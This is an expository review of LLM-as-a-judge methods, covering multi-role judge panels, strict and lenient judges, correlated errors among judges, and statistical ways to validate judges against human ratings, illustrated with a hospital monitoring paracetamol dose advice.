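*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for varied roles. Its judges were copies of one OpenAI model, each with its own role, such as "general public" or "critic". They took turns commenting, and each read the earlier comments first. They did not have to agree, and a majority vote or an average decided the result. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) reproduces a critic prompt of this kind, for a referee "whose primary role is to rigorously critique other evaluations". This critic's job is to look for gaps in the other judges' reasoning, not to give low scores.

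The main test had 80 open-ended questions, each with two chatbots' answers and a majority verdict from three people. ChatGPT alone matched the human verdict on 53.8% of them. A panel of two ChatGPT judges with the same role also scored 53.8%, but two with different roles scored 60.0%. With GPT-4, the panel raised accuracy from 61.3% to 63.8%.

On 80 questions, those gains amount to five questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4, which could easily be due to chance. An earlier method, which improved a single judge's prompting and showed it the answers in both orders, came within one question of the panel for each model. Accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four roles and fell with five, and longer discussions brought no clear gain.

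Hand-written roles are also somewhat arbitrary, since one researcher's "teacher" may care about grammar and another's about whether children enjoy the story. In *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a model draw the roles from research papers about the people the text is for. For questions about children's stories, the roles included parents, teachers and children. The model listed each group's concerns, with evidence from the papers, and turned each concern into a detailed persona. Judges in the same group scored the text separately and then discussed it, and the system averaged the groups' scores.

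The test used 70 question-and-answer pairs about stories and 102 summaries of medical research. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as every judge.

| Method | Stories: overall | Stories: suitable for young children | Stories: grammar | Medical summaries: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| ChatEval panel | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
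| Stakeholder panel, one-line roles | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Stakeholder panel, detailed personas | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The stakeholder panel did best overall and on suitability for children but worse than the single judge on grammar, perhaps because the teachers and parents focused on other qualities. Correlations from so few items are uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. One-line roles gave most of the improvement on the stories but did slightly worse than the single judge on the medical summaries, so the detail in the personas may matter more there.

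These results don't show that different roles caused the gain, because Chen and colleagues did not test an equally large panel with identical roles. The comparison with ChatEval may also be unfair. The ChatEval judges were prompted to compare two assistants but had only one text to judge, and in both published examples they wrote that the second assistant had provided nothing. In one example, the "general public" and the "critic" wrote identical comments despite their different roles.

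Discussion improved the average correlation with human ratings on both tasks. Judges in every Claude group agreed more after discussion, while agreement fell or stayed level in every group played by the other model, Qwen-3-235B. Discussion can therefore bring a panel's ratings closer to human ratings without making its judges agree more.

### A strict judge and a lenient judge

*Beyond Consensus* comes closer to separating the effect of roles from that of discussion. Song and colleagues used 600 Korean essays, each scored by two people, and 700 English news summaries, each scored by three. Six models scored the texts from 1 to 5 on criteria such as organisation and relevance. In each panel, the same model served as both judges.

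The strict judge was prompted to assume that an essay had flaws and to give no more than 3 without specific evidence of quality. The lenient judge had to give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. As in the exam study, these roles included scoring rules. Each judge first scored the text alone. In four further rounds, each saw the other's latest scores and reasons and could revise its own. The panel's result was the average of the two final scores.

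Song and colleagues then changed one part of this design at a time. They tested a strict judge alone to measure the effect of that role without discussion, and a panel of two judges with the same neutral prompt to measure the effect of discussion without opposing roles. In another version, the strict and lenient judges exchanged reasons but not scores, to test whether seeing one judge's score pulls the other towards it. They tested a lenient judge alone as an additional check.

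The study measured error with root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight than MAE does. For example, errors of 0 and 2 points have an MAE of 1 but an RMSE of 1.41. All figures are averages over the six models.

| Judge or panel | Essays: average score | Essays: RMSE | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: average score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
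| People | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Strict–lenient panel | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Neutral panel | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict–lenient panel, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

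On essays, giving the single judge a strict role raised its error by half but lowered its rank correlation only from 0.504 to 0.499, so the role changed the level of the scores far more than their order. Adding a lenient judge and four rounds of discussion barely reduced the error, to an RMSE of 0.935. The panel also ranked the essays worse than the strict judge alone.

The discussion between the strict and lenient judges favoured the strict one. The panel's average score was 2.90 on essays and 3.83 on summaries, below the midpoints between the two judges' separate averages, which were 3.15 and 3.95.

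The wording of the essay prompts may explain part of this. During the discussion, the strict judge "may raise" scores that were too harsh, but the lenient judge had to lower any high score it had given without evidence. The summary prompts were more balanced, and the panel's score was only 0.12 points below the midpoint on summaries, compared with 0.25 on essays. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation.

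They also say the lenient role had only about a tenth of the strict role's effect, but this is misleading. The shifts given earlier, −0.754 and −0.613 points for the strict role and small ones for the lenient role, match the distances from the human averages, not from the single judge's scores. Compared with the single judge, the strict role lowered essay scores by 0.61 points and the lenient role raised them by 0.23. On summaries, the shifts were about equal, at 0.26 down and 0.29 up. The single judge's prompt for summaries already called it "strict", which may have made the strict role's shift smaller and the lenient role's larger.

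Opposing roles account for most of the panel's extra error on essays, since the neutral panel had an RMSE of only 0.733. They account for less of the drop in rank correlation. Discussion between two neutral judges lowered the correlation from 0.504 to 0.451, and opposing roles lowered it further to 0.424. On summaries, the neutral panel did almost as well as the single judge.

When the two judges' scores were hidden from each other, they finished 0.39 points apart on essays instead of 0.18, and the error rose on both tasks. Seeing each other's scores apparently helped the judges agree and was not the main cause of the low scores.

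The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o mini, the strict–lenient panel more than doubled the error on essays, from 0.518 to 1.207. With Gemma-3-27B, the panel and the single judge were practically tied, at 0.526 and 0.528. Qwen3.5-27B did better as a neutral panel than as a single judge on both tasks, in error and in ranking. None of the four panels that gave the two roles to different models beat Gemma-3-27B working alone.

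The study tested only one pair of roles, one simple way of averaging and fairly small models (the largest open ones had 27 billion parameters). Its roles also differ from those of the stakeholder panel. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) sorts personas by background, personality and stance. A teacher and a parent have different backgrounds and may look for different things, while a strict and a lenient judge may see the same faults and disagree only about how many points to deduct. The results are therefore good evidence against mixing strict and lenient judges but weak evidence against mixing judges with different expertise.

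### Panels that share their mistakes

Even judges built on different models can make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The errors of the nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. It was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points behind the best model.

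A panel can still be useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best. On the first dataset, the nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points.

Giving judges different prompts may not make their votes much more independent. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested judges that predict which of two designs users will respond to better. Sixteen votes from one judge were equivalent to about two independent votes, and panels that mixed two prompts or two models did no better than unmixed ones, within the margin of error.

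Discussion can also help when the judges all have the same role. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), three copies of gpt-oss-120b judged models' written reasoning and then discussed it. They scored 82.3 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 69.3 for the best single judge. Nearly all of the gain came from recall, which fits the idea that one copy notices something the others missed. Discussion may work better here than on essays because the judges can check a step that one of them calls faulty, which is easier than settling whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4.

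### Do judges keep their roles?

A panel offers different viewpoints only if its judges stay in their assigned roles. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) examined whether they do in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three models act as advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable. Each scores a statement's factual quality, its respect for opponents and its emotional appeal from −2 to +2. According to *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), the advocates then see one another's scores and may revise their own, but must stay in role.

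Dietrich gave two models the charitable role for 30 English and 30 German statements, with five attempts at each. The prompt included a fact-check report. Using a separate prompt, Mistral Large labeled each response as supporting the statement, opposing it or taking neither side. On the English statements, Mistral Large stayed charitable in 67% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 39%. On the German ones, the figures were 68% and 48%.

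Whether Claude stayed in its charitable role depended heavily on how it rated the facts. It was charitable in all 44 attempts in which it rated an English statement's factual quality above zero, in 18 of the 35 with a rating of zero, and in none of the 71 with a rating of −1. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse pattern as the critical advocate, staying critical in every attempt with a rating of −2 and in 78% of those with −1, but in none with a rating of zero or higher.

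The two charitable advocates also left their role in different ways. Dietrich's figures imply that about 62% of Claude's lapses on English statements were critical, compared with 31% of Mistral's, and the rest were neutral. Critical lapses distort a panel's average more. If three advocates give −1, 0 and +1, the average is 0. It falls to −0.33 if the charitable advocate gives a neutral 0 instead, and to −0.67 if it gives a critical −1.

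The method may have biased these results in two ways. Mistral Large labelled the responses and was also one of the tested advocates, so it may have been more likely to label its own writing as charitable. The advocates also rated factual quality, and a model that had turned against a statement may have rated its facts lower as a result.

### When should the facts override the role?

Some of these lapses complied with the prompt's instruction that fact-check results always take priority over the role. With the original prompt, Claude stayed charitable in only 10% of attempts. Dietrich then added an instruction to look for a legitimate concern behind a statement even when the facts contradict it. The higher figures above come from that version.

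If the panel has to decide whether a claim is true, a judge with a charitable role should drop that role when it conflicts with the evidence. No role should lead a judge to defend the claim that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe. A judge with a critical role should likewise accept a well-supported claim, because an invented objection would add an error to the panel's average.

When a panel is meant to represent a disagreement that facts can't settle, a judge that leaves its role has failed. Claude stayed charitable in only 18% of attempts on ideologically charged English statements, compared with 50% on statements where the research evidence is divided. Some of the charged statements may contain factual errors, but evidence can't refute a political value the way it can refute a claim about a dose. Readers who see a "charitable" score will assume that a judge argued for the statement, so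 the system should at least report when that didn't happen.

One solution would be to ask separately whether the factual claims are accurate and what reasonable concern might lie behind them. The charitable advocate could then reject a false statistic about rents and still explain why tenants are worried. Dietrich's modified prompt is a step toward this but still asks for a single stance.

A role can also have too little effect to be useful. Laddha and colleagues suggest that well-trained judges apply a stable standard of correctness, which would explain why personas hardly changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy. A panel of such judges with different temperaments may cost more to run than one judge without adding much variety.

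### When a panel is likely to help

Different roles are most promising when each judge has something different to check. The earlier prompts for the dose and for clarity already form a small panel of this kind, though the judges don't discuss their ratings. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) proposes going further by giving each persona its own documented evidence to rate from. If such a panel has to give a single verdict, failing the reply when either judge finds a serious fault would work better than averaging their ratings.

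When all the judges on a panel answer the same question, they need to make different errors for the panel to do better than one judge. Choosing different models doesn't reliably achieve this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared six multi-role systems with single judges and found no benefit from choosing an auditor from another model family. Replacing a judge with one of the systems gained 10.0 points where their errors overlapped least and 3.0 where they overlapped most. Six systems are too few to establish a rule, but anyone with some human-labelled items can measure the overlap before paying for a panel.

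Discussion makes the most sense when a judge can show the others something they can verify. If the judges differ only in how harsh they are, averaging their separate scores is safer. On both the essays and the summaries, the midpoint between the strict and lenient judges' scores was closer to the human average than the panel's score after discussion, though a single neutral judge was even closer on the essays.

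The strict–lenient panel also needed ten calls for each text, and each stakeholder group used about 18,000 tokens per text. A fair test would compare a panel with one judge that has a good rubric and scores the text as many times as the same amount of compute allows.

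## How can a judge be checked against human ratings?

Testing judges on items that people have already rated can show whether a panel is worth paying for and whether a single judge is accurate enough to use. The test should use the same prompt, kind of content and form of verdict as the judge's real job, because a judge that does well on one task can fail on a similar one. The result also depends on who supplies the ratings.

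### How often do researchers check?

In a review of language-generation papers, Yang and colleagues found 679 that used an LLM judge, and 254 of those (37.4%) compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. Those 254 were 7.6% of all 3,334 papers in the review, most of which had no LLM judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* later mistakenly cited the 8% figure as a share of studies that use a judge, which makes validation look about five times rarer than it was.

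The correct figure is still low. Another 179 papers used both a judge and human raters but did not compare them, even though both rated at least one of the same qualities in about three quarters of these papers. The count may miss some checks because the search covered only papers that ran their own human evaluation, so a paper that relied on someone else's published test of its judge would not count.

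### A procedure in six steps

Suppose a hospital wants an LLM judge to monitor its chatbot for unsafe paracetamol doses. It could check the judge like this:

1. Write down the claim that the verdicts have to support. To report that 2% of replies are unsafe, the hospital needs an accurate rate. To block unsafe replies, it needs accurate verdicts on individual replies.
2. Draw a random sample of the chatbot's real replies. If unsafe doses are rare, add a separate batch of unsafe replies, because 100 random ones might contain only one or two.
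3. Ask at least three people to rate each reply independently, using the same instructions as the judge.
4. Measure how closely the people agree with each other.
5. Compare the judge with the people, one criterion at a time.
6. Repeat the comparison whenever the role, scoring rules, model or content changes.

How a judge will be used matters because its errors can cancel out. A judge that misses ten unsafe replies and wrongly flags ten safe ones reports the right rate of unsafe replies, but it would make 20 bad decisions if it blocked replies by itself. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, measure a judge's performance separately for estimating rates and for filtering replies.

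A judge's average agreement with human raters can hide weak agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but values ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across judges and criteria.

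### Who should the raters be?

Experts and crowdworkers barely agreed with each other in the SummEval dataset, so the same judge can look good or useless depending on which group's ratings it is checked against. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, measured the difference on 1,600 summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The scores of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A better judge would not have closed the gap, since the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

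Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't guessing. But their ratings depended mostly on which news article a summary came from, and hardly at all on which of the 16 systems had written it, so they were no help in comparing the systems. Narayanan could not identify the cause. The experts had seen each other's scores before a second round of rating, so the two panels differed in procedure as well as expertise.

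For the hospital, this means choosing raters to suit the claim. Pharmacists are the obvious people to rate whether a dose is safe, while patients may be better at rating whether the instructions are clear.

### Choosing a measure

| Verdict | Suitable measures | What they can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Sensitivity and specificity, plus kappa to compare with the human baseline | Kappa falls when one label is rare |
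| Score | Score offset and mean absolute error | The offset hides errors that cancel out, and the absolute error hides their direction |
| Ranking | Rank correlation | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| Pairwise choice | Agreement with and without ties, plus kappa | Agreement without ties hides how often the judge calls a tie |

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable items that it passes. If both are 0.9, kappa is 0.80 when half of the items are violations but only 0.14 when 1% are, even though the judge's accuracy on each kind of item is the same. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.9 in both cases.

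That average can also make a judge look better than it is. If 1% of 10,000 items are violations, the judge flags 90 of the 100 violations and 990 acceptable items. Eleven of every twelve flags are then false alarms, which matters a great deal to whoever reviews them.

Raw agreement is worth reporting too, but only alongside kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the labels on MT-Bench, with a kappa of only 0.511.

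### Is the judge as good as another rater?

Comparing a judge with the human baseline is harder than it looks. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls the agreement among its human raters the practical ceiling for a judge. But that study compared the judge with the average of three raters, which raises the ceiling. If a single rater's reliability is R₁, the reliability of an average of k raters is

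Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

For the SummEval experts' ratings of coherence, R₁ is 0.56, which is roughly the correlation between two experts, and R₃ is 0.79. A judge that perfectly predicted the average rating of a very large expert panel would have a correlation of √0.79, or 0.89, with the average of these three experts' ratings. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 with that average is therefore above the typical correlation between two experts but well below the ceiling of 0.89.

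A pooled human label, like the averaged marks in the exam study, can make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often happens when the raters disagree. A fairer method, similar to the exam study's harder test, compares the judge and each human rater against the same ratings.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a formal test. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. For labels, closeness is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label. Suppose the judge and two of three pharmacists flag a reply. When the third pharmacist is left out, the judge wins because it agrees with both of the others and the third pharmacist agrees with neither. When one of the first two is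 left out, the judge and that pharmacist each agree with one of the remaining two, and this tie counts as a win for both.

Let f be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and h the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if a statistical test shows that

f > h − ε

The term ε allows for the judge being cheaper than human raters. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. After correcting for multiple tests, they pass the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

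For example, suppose f is 0.80 and h is 0.85 on 100 items, so the pharmacist is ahead by 0.05. With ε at 0.2, the judge wins because the pharmacist's lead is significantly smaller than the allowance (t = −2.53). With ε at 0.1, the lead is not significantly smaller than the allowance (t = −0.84), so the judge doesn't win. A judge can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, and any report of a pass should include the value of ε.

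On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some version of the prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had matched the human baseline in the original study, though the newer test had only about 80 items per rater. Results also varied within a dataset. All the models tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on colour but struggled with shape. With ε at 0.2, 50 to 100 items were usually enough, while an ε of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

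The test works poorly when most items deserve the same rating. On SummEval, Mistral-7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral-7B did at least as well as the left-out expert on 62% of items, while GPT-4o did so on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced ratings and offer a modified test for such data. The hospital would need the modified test because a judge that passes every reply would tie with a careful pharmacist on all the safe replies.

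*AltRA-Test* (2026), a related method, allows different people to rate different items, which suits projects without a fixed panel. It checks whether replacing some of the human ratings with the judge's lowers agreement by more than a set margin, and about 100 items are often enough. It can't detect errors that the judge shares with the raters. If the pharmacists and the judge all overlook a missing warning about alcohol, the judge will still look like a good replacement.

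### Items with more than one defensible rating

An 8-gram daily maximum has one correct label, but "Is this reply clear?" may have two reasonable answers. If ten people have to choose yes or no and split evenly, the split could mean that five are sure the reply is clear and five are sure it isn't, or that all ten think either answer is reasonable and pick one at random.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. In the first case, 50% of the raters would accept "yes", and in the second, 100% would. Leaving aside careless mistakes, the relationship between the two kinds of rating is

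share who vote yes = share who accept only yes + g × share who accept both

where g is how often people pick "yes" when they could accept either. A judge may have a different g. If people give doubtful comments the benefit of the doubt and the judge doesn't, ordinary agreement figures will count many defensible verdicts as errors.

This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on rating the toxicity of online comments, the usual methods selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for ambiguity. The size of this gap depends on how the response sets are estimated, since existing ratings record only forced choices.

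A "maybe" option can serve the same purpose if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If raters use it often, the rubric may be vague, and rewriting it would help both the raters and the judge.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If the hospital only needs to know how many replies are unsafe, it can correct for the judge's errors. The share of replies that the judge flags has two parts, the unsafe replies it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake:

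flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and flags 27% of replies as unsafe. The true rate is (0.27 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.7, or 10%. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 replies are unsafe. The judge flags 90 of them and 180 of the 900 safe ones, for a total of 270, so the uncorrected figure is 2.7 times the true rate.

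The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags safe and unsafe replies equally often and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

### When the error rates change

The correction is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates as it did when people checked it. The table applies the correction from the example to two other types of content. The true rate is 10% and the sensitivity is 0.9 throughout.

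| Content | Specificity | Flagged rate | Result of the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that people checked | 0.80 | 27% | 10% |
| Second type | 0.95 | 13.5% | −9.3% |
| Third type | 0.75 | 31.5% | 16.4% |

The negative rate is impossible, so someone would notice the problem. The 16.4% rate is more dangerous because it looks plausible. Using the right specificity gives 10% for both types, so the hospital has to measure the error rates again for each role and content type.

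A judge's error rates can also depend on who wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge the answers of two small models, Gemma and Qwen, to the same biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

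Fiedler recommends measuring this quantity for each model before comparing them. A large difference between models is a reason not to use a shared correction, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that sharing one is safe. On maths questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were practically equal, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

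### Combining a few human ratings with many verdicts

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that human ratings alone give an unbiased estimate, but a less precise one than the judge's biased verdicts give. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. It adds the average human-minus-judge difference on the items that people rated to the judge's average over all items. If the judge gives 10,000 replies an average clarity score of 3.8, and scores a random 200 of them 0.4 points higher on average than people do, the estimate is 3.4.

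A later version, PPI++, decides how much weight the judge deserves:

estimate = H + λ(J − j)

H is the human average on the rated sample, J is the judge's average on all items, and j is the judge's average on the rated sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, while setting it to 0 leaves only the human average. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise.

To see what the judge contributes, take the dose monitor again, with a true rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Suppose pharmacists label 200 random replies and the judge labels a practically unlimited number. The standard formulas give these 95% margins of error:

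| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists' labels alone | ±4.2 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±7.7 |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 |

The corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone, because uncertainty about the judge's specificity adds to the uncertainty of the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes. By their formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone when the true rate is 50%, and above about 0.93 when it is 10%.

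With PPI++, the 200 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 258 labels would give alone, a modest gain. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, the same 200 labels would match the precision of about 900.

The correction does have the advantage that it remains valid when the share of violations differs between the rated items and the real replies, so the hospital can use the extra batch of unsafe replies from step 2. By contrast, the basic form of prediction-powered inference needs a representative sample. Most methods of this kind also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people rate next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

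### Checking again after a change

If the hospital changes the judge's role or model, it can test the new version on replies that pharmacists have already labelled, keeping some aside so that nobody tunes the prompt to fit the whole set. New content requires new ratings, and a new chatbot may too, as the comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed.

A larger judge may not be more accurate on every kind of comparison, so it needs its own check. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) replaced a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on deliberately misleading comparisons but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on more ordinary ones. The paper also recommends reporting how often the program failed to read a verdict. In its debate experiment, the program counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A and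 did not record how many there were.

Comparing two prompts, as in the earlier tests of rewording, also requires running each one more than once. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen judge identical prompts under different labels. With two runs per prompt, a simple measure showed an effect of wording even though the wording was the same. The effect disappeared after they corrected for random variation. Reducing the randomness in the judge's output made its repeated verdicts more consistent but increased the real effect of wording almost fivefold. A judge that gives the same verdict every time may therefore still depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

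### Editing the text instead of rating it

Controlled edits can reveal some of a judge's errors without a full set of human ratings. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses edits that reverse the meaning of a response, which should change the verdict, and edits that paraphrase it or add blank lines, which shouldn't. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) edits the source documents instead, so that an answer they used to support becomes wrong. If the hospital changed the maximum dose in the judge's reference leaflet from 4 grams to 3, a reply that says 4 should fail. A judge that still passes it is probably relying on memory rather than the leaflet.

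A test needs both harmless edits, such as added blank lines, and edits that should change the verdict, such as a dangerous dose, because a judge that gives every text the same verdict would pass a test made only of harmless edits. Chen and colleagues proposed using both kinds and tried them on seven judges that decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. The judges then kept 94.5% of those verdicts on average, but changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The judges detected edits that made a claim cover more situations better than edits that only made it sound more certain.

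These tests still need some human judgment. Chen and colleagues had people decide whether each edit should change the verdict, because using a model would have tested models against each other. The edits also cover only the errors that someone thought to create, so they can't be used to measure how many real replies a judge gets wrong.

### Are human ratings a good enough standard?

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement with human ratings is weak evidence that a judge works, because the ratings may not measure what researchers think they do. Researchers often define criteria vaguely or not at all, and they disagree about what expertise raters need. A judge that agrees with such ratings may have learned to measure the wrong thing.

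In SummEval, for example, the original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Three later studies compared LLM judges with those ratings, but none showed the judge five summaries at once. One used a scale from 1 to 3 with its own definition of fluency, and another gave no definition. The third used the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. A low correlation could therefore mean that the judge was poor or that it had a different task from the raters.

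Agreement with an accepted measure, called convergent validity, is only one kind of evidence. Content validity requires the score to cover everything that matters, so a safety score that ignores dangerous drug combinations would lack it. Discriminant validity requires the score to stay separate from other qualities, which halo effects can prevent. Predictive validity requires the score to predict something observable, such as whether patients who read the reply can say how many tablets to take and when.

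*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed the agreement between human raters in subjective domains. That conclusion is too broad, because judges fall well short on some datasets. It also doesn't answer the critique, because raters can agree with each other, as the SummEval crowdworkers did, without measuring the right thing.

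A better answer is to limit the claim. If the hospital already employs human reviewers, it may only need to know whether the judge would do their job about as well. The alternative annotator test can support that claim even if the reviewers are imperfect, but it can't show that the replies are safe. To check safety, the hospital should compare the doses with the official maximum, which doesn't depend on any rater's opinion. Clarity has no official standard, but the hospital could ask patients to work out a dosing schedule from the replies and see whether they make fewer mistakes with replies that scored high for clarity.
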